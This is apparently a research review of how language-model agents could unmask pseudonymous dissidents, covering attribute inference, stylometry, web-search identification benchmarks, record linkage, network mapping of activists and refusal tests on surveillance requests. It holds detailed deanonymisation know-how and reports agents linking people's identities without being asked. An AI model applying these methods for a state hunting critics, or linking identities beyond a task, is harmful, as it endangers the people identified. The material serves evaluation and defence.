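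Du and colleagues tested the last step only lightly. They entered the inferred location, occupation, education and sex of the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and only one candidate for one of them, but the researchers had no confirmed identity to check that match against. In another test, a model named up to 95% of verified Twitter users from their inferred profiles, but the researchers had told it that each target was a well-known public figure. The model could have succeeded by recalling information about celebrities, which would not help identify people who are not well known.

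They also noticed that Reddit users who revealed sensitive things about themselves tended to give away less about who they were. If dissidents do the same, average results for forum users will overstate dissidents' risk of being identified.

### Recognising an author by style

Lermen's matching system relies mostly on what people say. Authorship attribution tries to use writing style, which would matter for a dissident who never mentions a job or a city. Language models have made less difference to authorship attribution than the work on attributes might suggest.

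*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on English news articles. When the agent had to find candidate authors itself, it identified no authors correctly. With a prepared database of authors and their earlier articles, it ranked the right author first 7.8% of the time. It did much better, with an F1 score of 0.83, when it only had to decide whether a particular suspect had written an article. But it had up to 500 of the suspect's articles to learn from, and the suspect had written half of the test articles.

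Much of that performance came from statistics such as sentence length and the share of words used only once. With 500 samples, adding these to the model's own assessment of style raised the score from 0.68 to 0.83. The method also did much worse when a model rewrote the articles specifically to hide the features that had identified the author. The score dropped to 0.56, and the success rate with the prepared database fell from 15.6% to 1.2%, counting any appearance of the right author in the top three as a success.

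Small candidate lists can make such systems look better than they are. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one method reached about 85% accuracy on film reviews and blogs, but with only ten possible authors. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three open-weight (downloadable) models only the text and the candidates' labels. The best model scored 43.3% with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with 33% and 6.7% for random guessing. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model narrowed five possible authors of a scientific text to about two and kept the true author a little over half the time, compared with 40% for picking two at random.

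Matching is more accurate when a system can use subject matter as well as style. *ECHO* (2026) linked anonymous peer reviews to papers that the reviewers had submitted themselves. With a median of 414 candidate papers, the right one was among the top ten for 63.4% of reviews, compared with about 2% by chance. Accuracy remained substantial after an AI model rewrote the reviews to remove traces of style. Disguising one's writing style therefore gives limited protection to someone who keeps writing about the same specialised subject.

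Language models may be able to recognise well-known writers without a candidate list. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from unpublished drafts, including text from her schooldays. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) adds that a friend repeated the test on another computer and got the same result. In informal repeats described in *Claude knows who you are*, Claude identified other bloggers from longer extracts but failed to identify one of them from much shorter ones.

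These anecdotes are about people with a great deal of signed writing online, and nobody has counted how often the model wrongly attributes other people's texts to such writers. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills describes a case in which a model attributed another person's writing to Piper. Mills, a blogger with a much smaller following, expects that Claude could not identify the author of a month of anonymous daily posts in ten guesses. If that is right, the dissidents most likely to be recognized by their style are journalists and established commentators who start writing under a pseudonym after years of publishing under their own names.

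## Experiments in which agents search the open web for a person

An agent searching the open web doesn't start with a list of candidates, as matching experiments do. It reads an anonymous text, chooses what to search for, reads the results and searches again until it names someone or stops without an answer. A security service looking for a critic abroad often has no list either, because it holds no register of the people who live in that country.

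Because the list is missing, nobody knows how many people the agent ruled out, or how much worse it would do in a larger population. Lermen and colleagues add that they could not separate their agent's contribution from the search engine's. Each of their tests also gives only one pair of precision and recall figures, so it doesn't show how precision would change at a different level of recall.

### Scientists interviewed about AI

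In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether a searcher could identify the 125 scientists interviewed. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, and an unusual project can be traced to one publication even if the description contains no names.

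Li first had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each candidate from "very low" to "very high". Li repeated the search until no new "very high" matches appeared, then checked those matches by hand. Seven interviews had a "very high" match, and Li accepted the matches for six of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

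The six matches amount to 25% of the 24 interviews but only about 5% of the 125 scientists. Each match was to a publication, which did not always identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors, unlike a thesis, only narrows the search to a team. Li also had no ground truth to check the matches against, and judged them correct because too many details agreed for coincidence.

In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review. The agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same group, so publishing the new one would probably complete the match. A text that is safe when released can therefore identify someone later. Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

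Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the same scientists. It named 11, and the researchers accepted nine of those identifications after checking by hand. In the other 22 cases, the agent either refused or found no one, so the result reflects how often the model refused as well as its ability to identify people.

### Forum users with known names

For their other tests, Lermen and colleagues used people whose names they already knew:

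| Group | People | Correct | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists (judged by hand) | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

These results depend heavily on what the researchers left in the profiles. They deleted personal websites, account names and code repositories, because a search for any of those would lead directly to the owner. They kept employers, universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. They consider the edited Hacker News profiles much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

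The career-advice group is probably the best guide to how often the agent would find a cautious person. Many of these users discussed software engineering in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project, and the agent found only a quarter of the group. The group had just 36 people, though, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 40%.

At $1 to $4 per profile, running the agent on a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. A ministry would more likely use a cheaper model to find the accounts that criticize the government and run the agent only on those.

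Lermen and colleagues estimated that the work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not test this by timing one on the same profiles. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed human experts on an easier task, collecting facts about someone whose name and affiliation they already had. The experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts. An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 21 minutes and found 96 facts, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. With GPT-4o, it found 70 in about five minutes. Nobody has published a comparable timing for working out who an unnamed person is.

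### AgentDoxx: invented interviews about real people

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to supply the ground truth that the Anthropic interviews lack. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts about each person from those pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then used the facts to write an invented interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. Human reviewers checked the transcripts that other models had flagged as too revealing. The researchers also removed all personal names and the names of companies the speaker had founded.

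Thirty people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But an interview can sound real and still contain more clues than a real one would. GPT-5.4-mini was told to include as many of the facts as it naturally could, and it included about half.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each combining a model, a reasoning effort level, and web search turned on or off. They told the agents to identify the interviewee, allowed up to ten searches, and blocked results from the forum used to find the subjects. The best five each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the 822 people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which a ministry could run without the developer's knowledge.

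An interview counted as solved if any name the agent proposed was right, and agents often proposed several. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, so an official who received the full output would have had more wrong names than right ones.

The identification rate was much lower for real interviews. Wen and Li also searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviewees and confirmed matches for 43, or 3.4%. They used a weaker model for most of that work and accepted a match only if repeated runs agreed, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because everyone in AgentDoxx had sought an audience and had a public page.

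Longer searches didn't help much. The five best configurations had almost the same accuracy, though their average time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds. Accuracy depended on whether the agent reached a page that named the person. When it did, it identified the person in 91% of cases, but even the best configuration reached such a page for only 53% of the interviews.

### Memory and retrieval

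An agent can identify someone from what it finds online or from what it learned in training. To separate the two, Wen and Li ran four models with web search switched off. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, identified 2.8%.

This shows what the models can do from memory, but not how they use memory when search is available. Wen and Li therefore looked at the order of events in the successful runs. If an agent searched for the person's name before any result had mentioned it, the name must have come from the model, and the agent used the search only to check it. If a result mentioned the name first, the agent probably got it from the search.

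Kimi K3 first got the name from memory in 22.4% of all interviews and from search in 19.1%. GLM-5.3 Flash also split about equally between the two. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort first got the name from search three to five times as often as from memory.

Wen and Li checked this classification by rerunning the solved interviews without search. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash still succeeded about 80% of the time where they had recalled the name first, but only 25% and 18% of the time, respectively, where search had supplied it. The order of events is therefore a good but imperfect guide to where a name came from.

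Newer models can recognise many more people from memory. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers and must have recognised the reviewers from their other work.

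The same model gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate depended on how much the user had posted in that forum over the previous year:

| User's activity in the forum | Comments attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| More than 500 posts | 69% |

A username is not a legal name, but it can connect an anonymous text to an account that gives away more.

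These counts are better evidence than the anecdotes about bloggers whom Claude recognised. They support Mills's view that obscurity protects people, but they also show that a person can be recognisable without being famous. For example, somebody who posts ten times a week in a small programming forum may be recognisable despite having no reputation outside it.

The models can also rate, with some accuracy, how familiar a person is to them. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 only the reviewers' names and asked how familiar each one was. It later identified 76% of the reviews by people it had rated most familiar and none by people it had rated unknown. More reasoning helped most with people between these extremes. For Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, though this group was small.

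A dissident who deletes an old blog may eventually disappear from search results, but deleting it does not change models that have already trained on the blog.

### Confidence labels

The agents in AgentDoxx also rated their own confidence in each name. When Wen and Li kept only the names rated "high" or "very high", precision for the six strongest configurations with search rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An official could apply this filter at no extra cost. But the filter lowers recall, keeping between 17% and 92% of the correct names depending on the configuration.

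The accuracy of the confidence labels varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 97% of the names it rated "very high" but only 44% of those it rated "high". Without search, Kimi K3 became more cautious, and its confident answers stayed accurate. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the precision of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%. Before relying on a model's labels, a searcher would need to test it on people whose identities were already known, which a government could easily do with its own employees.

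A more serious problem is that everyone in AgentDoxx could in principle be found, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent confidently names somebody when the real author has no public trace.

The real Anthropic interviews give a rough error rate. GPT-5.4-mini named a specific person in 72 of the 1,250 interviews, and only 42 of those names held up when Wen and Li repeated the search. If the other 30 were all wrong, the agent named the wrong person in about 2.4% of interviews. Suppose a ministry searches 10,000 accounts, of which 100 have owners who can be found, and the agent finds half of them. At the same error rate, it would produce 50 correct names and about 240 wrong ones, a precision of 17%.

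That estimate is for a single run of a fairly weak model. Repeating the search removed the 30 unstable names, and a ministry could do the same for a few times the cost. But agreement between runs does not prove that a name is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Defences

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the interviews. They chose interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so the success rate without any defence is higher than for the full set.

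| Change | Average of 12 configurations | Most successful configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as risky | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instruct the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

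The last column matters more for a dissident, since a state can choose the best model available. Researchers commonly mask names when they release text, but the most successful configuration still identified 85% of the people. The clues were mostly ordinary details, such as a job, a type of project and the years it lasted.

False details worked better, though at least one configuration still solved 99 of the 143 interviews. Software had replaced the true details one phrase at a time and missed some, so the altered interviews contained contradictions. Several models detected these, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. A dissident who tells one consistent false story might do better, but nobody has tested that. Planting false facts among many true ones seems to achieve little. When Chen and colleagues added fabricated information to subjects' web pages, almost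 none of it entered the agents' profiles.

A false lead can also cause an agent to name the wrong person. When an agent in AgentDoxx reached a page naming the right person but did not choose that person, it named another specific individual in 82% of cases.

The instruction not to identify anyone produced the lowest average, but much of the effect was superficial. The agents withheld a name in 989 of 1,716 attempts. In 37% of those, the right name had appeared in their search results, and in 58% the answer described the person's distinguishing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction, so scoring only its final answers would have shown a perfect defence, even though it had retrieved the name for 62% of the interviews.

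Evaluators should therefore examine the searches as well as the answers, even when a task seems harmless. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents linked records to people without being explicitly asked. The instruction would also not protect dissidents from a ministry that runs its own agent, because the ministry writes the agent's instructions.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) tested a more thorough way of rewriting text. It used 53 of the real Anthropic interviews for which an earlier search had found the interviewee or narrowed the candidates to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. The system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to work out which details make the interviewee findable. It then masks those details, writes several vaguer versions of the text and keeps the one that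 reveals least.

Three agents then tried to identify the people again:

| Treatment of the text | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each person | 0 to 7 | 69% to 76% |

"Information kept" is the share of linked facts about who the person is and what they said that a model could still recover. Under the detailed instructions, the rewriting model had to preserve useful content as well as privacy, and it kept much of what identified the person. At its strictest setting, a method that replaces words at random stopped every agent but left none of the linked facts recoverable.

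AURA could help an organisation that publishes testimony from dissidents. Open-weight models did the rewriting as well as GPT-4.1, so the organisation could do most of the work on its own computers, although the first step sends clues to a search engine. According to the paper, the method offers no guarantee against stronger models. It also cannot help with posts that a state has already collected.

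Rewriting text protects a writer less when the model is already familiar with their work. Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of Reddit comments while keeping their meaning, which reduced Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy from 17% to 10%. For short stories by writers very familiar to Opus, the number identified fell only from 32 of 34 to about 28.

### Applying the results to dissidents

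The people in these studies were mostly scientists, software engineers and others with a public professional life. In AgentDoxx, a configuration confidently and correctly identified, on average, 51% of professors but 6% of actors. Professors have institutional pages and publication lists that together describe one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. Confident names were correct 48% of the time for actors, compared with 90% for professors.

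Dissidents probably vary just as much in how easy they are to identify. The best configuration for journalists identified 48 of the 128 in the set, and an exiled reporter with years of signed articles may be about as easy to find as those journalists. A factory worker who posts about a strike may have no public page for the agent to retrieve. Activists may also omit their job and city from their posts or lie about them.

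The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed a group of studies that used language models to automate the collection of public information. None of the studies tested sources in languages other than English, encrypted platforms or deliberately misleading content. Many dissidents write in other languages, on messaging apps, for readers who understand what they leave out, so it is also uncertain how well the findings apply to them.

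These differences suggest that the headline rates are too high for most dissidents. An unsuccessful search can still cause harm, because an agent that cannot name someone may report their profession and career history, which a ministry could check against its own registers.

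## Tests of combining leaked datasets and mapping networks of activists

To check an agent's findings against a register, a ministry has to decide which entry, if any, belongs to the person the agent described. This task, called record linkage, is easy when both files contain the same unique number. A database can join a leaked shop file to a donor list by national identity number in seconds, and a language model would not improve the matching. Linkage is difficult when the files share only names, dates and addresses, which often contain mistakes.

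### Matching by probability

The standard method dates from 1969, when the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter worked out how to combine evidence from several imperfect fields. For each field, the searcher estimates how likely the observed result would be if the two records belonged to one person, and how likely it would be if they belonged to two. The ratio shows how strongly the field counts for or against a match. Here is an invented pair:

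| Field | Shop file | Donor list | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Daria | Darya | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Surname | Volkova | Volkova | 90% | 0.5% | 180 |
| Birth year | 1988 | 1988 | 95% | 2% | 47.5 |
| Street | Mill Lane | Station Road | 30% | 99.9% | 0.3 |

The two spellings of the first name are close enough to count as agreement. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 231,000, assuming that errors in one field are independent of errors in the others. If the donor list has 100,000 entries and exactly one belongs to the shopper, the odds for any entry start at about 1 to 100,000. Multiplying those odds by 231,000 raises them to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. If the list had a million entries, the same two records would have a 19% chance of belonging to the same person.

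Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, tested two free programs that use this method, fastLink and Splink. Both estimate the percentages from the files being compared, without confirmed matches to learn from. Their weakness is comparing names by spelling. "Robert" and "Roberta" get a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, while "Robert" and "Bob" get 0.50. If the donor list were in Cyrillic, both of the shopper's names would count as disagreements, and the combined ratio would drop from 231,000 to about 0.14, which would count against a match.

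### What models add to matching

Dasanaike compared Splink and fastLink with EnsembleLink, which shortlists candidates by spelling and by embedding, then uses small language models to help score each pair. One task was to search a list of a million people for voters who had moved house, using only names and birth years. EnsembleLink had an F1 score of 97.5%, compared with 97.4% for Splink and 96.7% for fastLink.

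Another task was to match names in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, to their English forms. EnsembleLink scored 75.9%, against 5.5% for fastLink and 3.7% for Splink. A simple program that converted the names to Latin letters before comparing them scored 35.0%, so the models add less than this gap suggests.

Dasanaike also altered voter records in one way at a time. The older programs did about as well as EnsembleLink with light misspellings, missing values and dropped middle names, and scored four to six points higher on nicknames. Only EnsembleLink did well when the first name and surname were swapped or the names were in another script. Adding more fields, such as city and street, brought the scores of all three methods close together.

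The cross-language matching also produced many false links. When Dasanaike removed the true match for a fifth of the names, EnsembleLink still linked 34% of those names to another entry on the list, compared with 6.5% in the voter test. A false positive rate F of 34% is far too high for searching a whole population.

Chatbot-style models have done well at judging whether two records already paired by a search refer to the same entity. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 99.0% and a small open-weight model 98.2%. The rule-based system that had been in use at OpenSanctions, which maintains the database, scored 91.3%. All three scores are inflated, because a third of the pairs were automatic matches and answering "same" every time would have scored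 87.0%.

The errors on non-matching pairs are more informative. Smith and colleagues report that the rule-based system wrongly matched about 62% of these pairs and GPT-4o about 4%. OpenSanctions had deliberately set its system to flag too many pairs because analysts checked them afterwards. But the system also gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men with the same name and country but different fathers and identity numbers. A model that detects such conflicts could save a ministry many hours of checking namesakes.

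In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) used 12,200 invented bank customers to test both the search for possible matches and the model's judgment of them. The task resembles checking a leaked customer file against a list of activists. The model can judge only the matches that the search finds. An ordinary search that tolerates misspellings found every listed person whose name was in its original form, but only 69% of those with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding an embedding search raised this to 74%.

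Three open-weight models then reviewed the customers whom the ordinary search had flagged. The most selective model referred 7 of 1,653 innocent customers for further investigation, compared with 298 for a rule that checked dates of birth. It also wrongly cleared 17 of 1,097 listed people, while the rule cleared none. The counts of listed people exclude 21 faulty test cases that Huyut found after the main analysis. The search missed far more people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names than the models did. This matters for exiles, whose names may be spelled differently in each country's records.

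Some poor results understate what a model could do with a little adjustment. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked small open-weight models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to one person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of true pairs written in Latin letters but only 8.5% of those in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Much of the problem was that the model rejected true pairs too readily. In a held-out test, moving its decision threshold raised the share of true Devanagari pairs it accepted from 6% to 81%, and the share of false ones from 1% to 5%. Evaluators should therefore record a model's confidence as well as its yes-or-no answers.

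### The Netflix test and unrequested links

Ko and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce the 2008 matching of film ratings without a specialist to design the method. They gave each agent 1,000 unnamed Netflix records and a few ratings from one of them, with some scores and dates altered, and asked it to find that record.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
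| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The classical method's results are given as a range because the researchers tried two limits on how far dates could differ, 14 and 21 days. They had shifted the dates by up to 21 days, so the 21-day limit is the fairer baseline. Using it reduces GPT-5's lead with two ratings from 23 percentage points to 19.

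The lead almost disappears with eight ratings because the data are already in columns. A formula can use nearly all the information in a table of films, scores and dates, and eight ratings are usually enough to single out one record in 1,000. With two ratings, several records fit about equally well. GPT-5 did better in these cases by weighing minor clues, such as how close the dates were and how the person usually rated films. Claude often did not narrow the candidates to one.

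The agents could write and run their own code, so some of the work they replaced may have been a programmer's. That could still be valuable to an agency that has no one to build a matching system. But every target was in the pool, so the test did not measure F.

In the same study, the InferLink benchmark tested whether agents link people when nobody asks them to. Each test had two invented tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appeared in both. An ordinary request might be to find out whether customers who write reviews also spend more. The agents linked the person this often:

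| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

A developer that looked only for requests to identify people would miss the links in the first row. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rate of those links to 7% or less for all three models. When the request was to find a particular person, the same instruction cut Claude's success at the legitimate part of the task from 99% to 45%. The tables were tiny, so these rates may not hold for a leaked database with millions of rows.

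Ko and colleagues also tested free text, which has no columns for a formula to use. They picked 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing ones that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. A web-searching agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. It named one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations. The researchers had selected both sets for their clues, so the results do not show what share of the people in a leaked archive an agent could identify.

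### From a table of groups to a network

Once an agency has names, it may want to know who organises the others. The sociologist Kieran Healy showed that this can take little data. In *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere* (2013), he plays a British official in 1772 who has only a table showing which of seven organisations each of 254 people in the Boston area belonged to.

The method works the same way with four invented people and three groups:

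| | Choir | Book club | Strike fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To measure the tie between two people, we multiply their entries column by column and add the results. For Ana and Ben this gives (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 2, the number of groups they share. Doing the same for every pair produces a network:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
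|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

Betweenness, one measure of how central a person is, counts the shortest routes between other people that pass through that person. Ana and Chloe can reach Dan only through Ben, so Ben scores 2 and everyone else scores 0.

Paul Revere had the highest betweenness in Healy's table, at 3,839, and the next person had 2,185. Revere later became famous for warning of a British advance. Ordinary statistical software can calculate betweenness without a language model.

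Healy's result makes the task look easier than it would be for a real security service. The memberships came from the historian David Hackett Fischer, who already knew which groups had mattered. One of the seven columns was a list of London's enemies, and people on that list may never have met. Revere's rank also depends on the measure used. Three men ranked above him by eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to ties with other central people.

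Small mistakes in the table can also change who looks central. If the table wrongly lists Dan as a choir member, Dan and Chloe can reach each other through either Ana or Ben. Ana and Ben then score 0.5 each, so Ana looks as important as Ben.

A record linkage error can even create an organiser who doesn't exist. Suppose the Ben in the strike fund is a different person from the Ben in the choir and the book club. Neither connects the groups, so both should score 0, but merging their records produces a single Ben who seems to connect them.

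Social-graph deanonymisation identifies people from the pattern of their ties. Suppose a leaked call log lists the same four people under code numbers, and each tie in the network appears as calls between two of them. An official who knows the network from another source can identify Ben, the only person with three contacts, and Dan, the only person with one. Ana and Chloe both have two contacts, so the official would need more information, such as the number of calls, to tell them apart. In a larger network, each person the official identifies helps identify that person's contacts. Ordinary software can also do this matching once the ties are in a table.

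### Turning documents into the table

Language models can therefore help with network analysis mainly by filling in the table of connections. An agency may have seized thousands of chats, letters and meeting notes that nobody has time to read. Relation extraction is the task of finding which people, places and organisations are connected in a text, and how.

*FineREX* (Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi, 2026) tested how well language models find relationships described in American court documents about human smuggling. Two student annotators marked 2,591 relationships in 512 short passages. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose open-weight model, found 15% of the relationships in the test passages, and 53% of the ones it reported were correct. A much smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on about 400 of the passages found 57% with the same precision.

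Nearly half of the reported ties were wrong even after training. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. The scores also depend on the annotators' rules about what counts as a relationship, and the trained model had more chance to learn those rules.

Long documents create another problem because they may refer to the same person by full name, by nickname and as "the driver". Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera (2025) found in *LINK-KG* that existing systems often failed to connect such references, which fragmented the network. Feldman and colleagues reduced the share of duplicate entries in long documents from 17.8% to 11.2%. Duplicates matter most for the people who appear most often, since splitting an organiser into three entries can make each entry look minor.

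Models can already extract social networks from text in large numbers, but checking those networks is harder. *A City of Millions* (2025) presents 70,509 networks that models extracted from fiction and nonfiction, and acknowledges that good evaluation methods are lacking, partly because readers can interpret the same relationships differently.

Other studies give models a finished network and ask questions about it. In early tests these networks were very small, with at most 20 nodes, or points, in one well-known benchmark and an average of 12.3 in another, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation via Random Walks* (2026). *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (2026) reports that accuracy at finding shortest paths fell substantially as networks grew from 50 to 100 nodes. Betweenness depends on the shortest paths between every pair of people, and Healy's 254 people form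 32,131 pairs.

This weakness may not matter much in practice, because a model that can write code can use ordinary software for the calculation. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with and without code on 202 tasks, using networks of 10 to 10,000 nodes. The results with code are the ones to use for estimating uplift, because a competent analyst would calculate betweenness with software rather than by reading a list of ties.

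### A test with an invented organisation

Evaluators could isolate how much a language model helps by inventing an organisation and hiding it in a collection of documents. They might create 200 people, 40 of them activists, and decide in advance who works with whom, who gives money and who is only a relative. They would then have complete ground truth, including which people have no ties.

The documents would then reveal those ties imperfectly. They could include chats, minutes and receipts in several languages and at least two scripts, with nicknames, misspellings and missing dates. Some ties should be clear from a single document, and others only from two read together. The collection also needs misleading cases, such as namesakes, relatives who message each other daily and a person friends jokingly call "the boss". A second collection should contain no organisation at all, to test whether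 the model reports one anyway.

The evaluators would build one table of ties with the model and another with keyword search and older extraction software, then run the same network program on both. The difference in results would be the model's uplift over those tools. Running the program on the true table would show how much of the remaining error comes from extraction and how much from the measure of centrality.

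Three scores are needed, as an invented result shows. Suppose the evaluators planted 300 ties and ten central people:

| | Older software | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted ties found | 90 | 240 |
| Ties invented | 60 | 160 |
| Central people named, out of 10 | 3 | 6 |

Precision is 60% in both columns. The model finds almost three times as many real ties, but it also produces 100 more false ones. Evaluators should also count how many uninvolved people those false ties involve. They need to score the identification of central people separately, because a few errors in the wrong place can distort the ranking more than many errors at the edges of the network.

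The documents would have to be realistic for the scores to be useful. Documents written by a model may state relationships more clearly than real activists would, so evaluators should check whether people can tell them from genuine chats. Evaluators should also write new documents for each round of testing, so that the models being tested cannot have seen the answers in training.

Each of these studies covers only part of this test. Huyut and Smith and colleagues measured whether records match, Feldman and colleagues measured extraction from English court documents, and the graph benchmarks start from networks that are already correct. None of them measured how well a model finds ties in informal chats across several languages, how many uninvolved people it connects to activists, or how often its mistakes change who appears to be in charge.

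## Tests of whether models refuse surveillance requests

A model that can match accounts or map a network may still refuse to do so for a security service. In a refusal test, evaluators send a model requests it should turn down and count how many it refuses. This measures the model's propensity to help. It doesn't measure uplift, because graders check only whether a response contains some guidance and don't compare that guidance with what an official could have found in an hour with a search engine.

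Refusals can also distort tests of capability, as in Lermen and colleagues' test on interviewed scientists. One remedy is to test a second version of the model with less training to refuse. Anthropic does this when it tests whether Claude can run a political influence campaign.

### Openly abusive requests

For *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) assembled 585 requests about political harms, 98 of them about surveillance. They based many on historical cases, such as the East German secret police, and dropped any request that could plausibly have been innocent. They then used HarmBench, an automated grader, to assess whether each response fulfilled the request.

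| Model | Surveillance requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% |

The bottom five are small open-weight models, so the table doesn't show whether large open-weight models also comply more often than closed ones. All eight models are now old. Claude did worst on surveillance out of the seven categories, and it fulfilled no requests in two of the others. The paper's overall scores are hard to interpret, since Mistral's overall score is lower than its score in any category.

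Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* is a newer test that covers more kinds of abuse. Hall drew its 138 scenarios from the methods of past authoritarian governments, including mass surveillance, disinformation and the use of customer data to find a company's critics. Hall ran them on five models in March 2026 and had other language models grade each response from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

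When the request was open, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the time. Grok 4 complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

### The same aims in ordinary tasks

Hall wrote the requests at six levels of difficulty, from open requests through euphemisms, documents and longer conversations to coding tasks. In the coding tasks, the model has to make a routine change to a program, such as fixing a bug, and only the surrounding code shows what the program is for.

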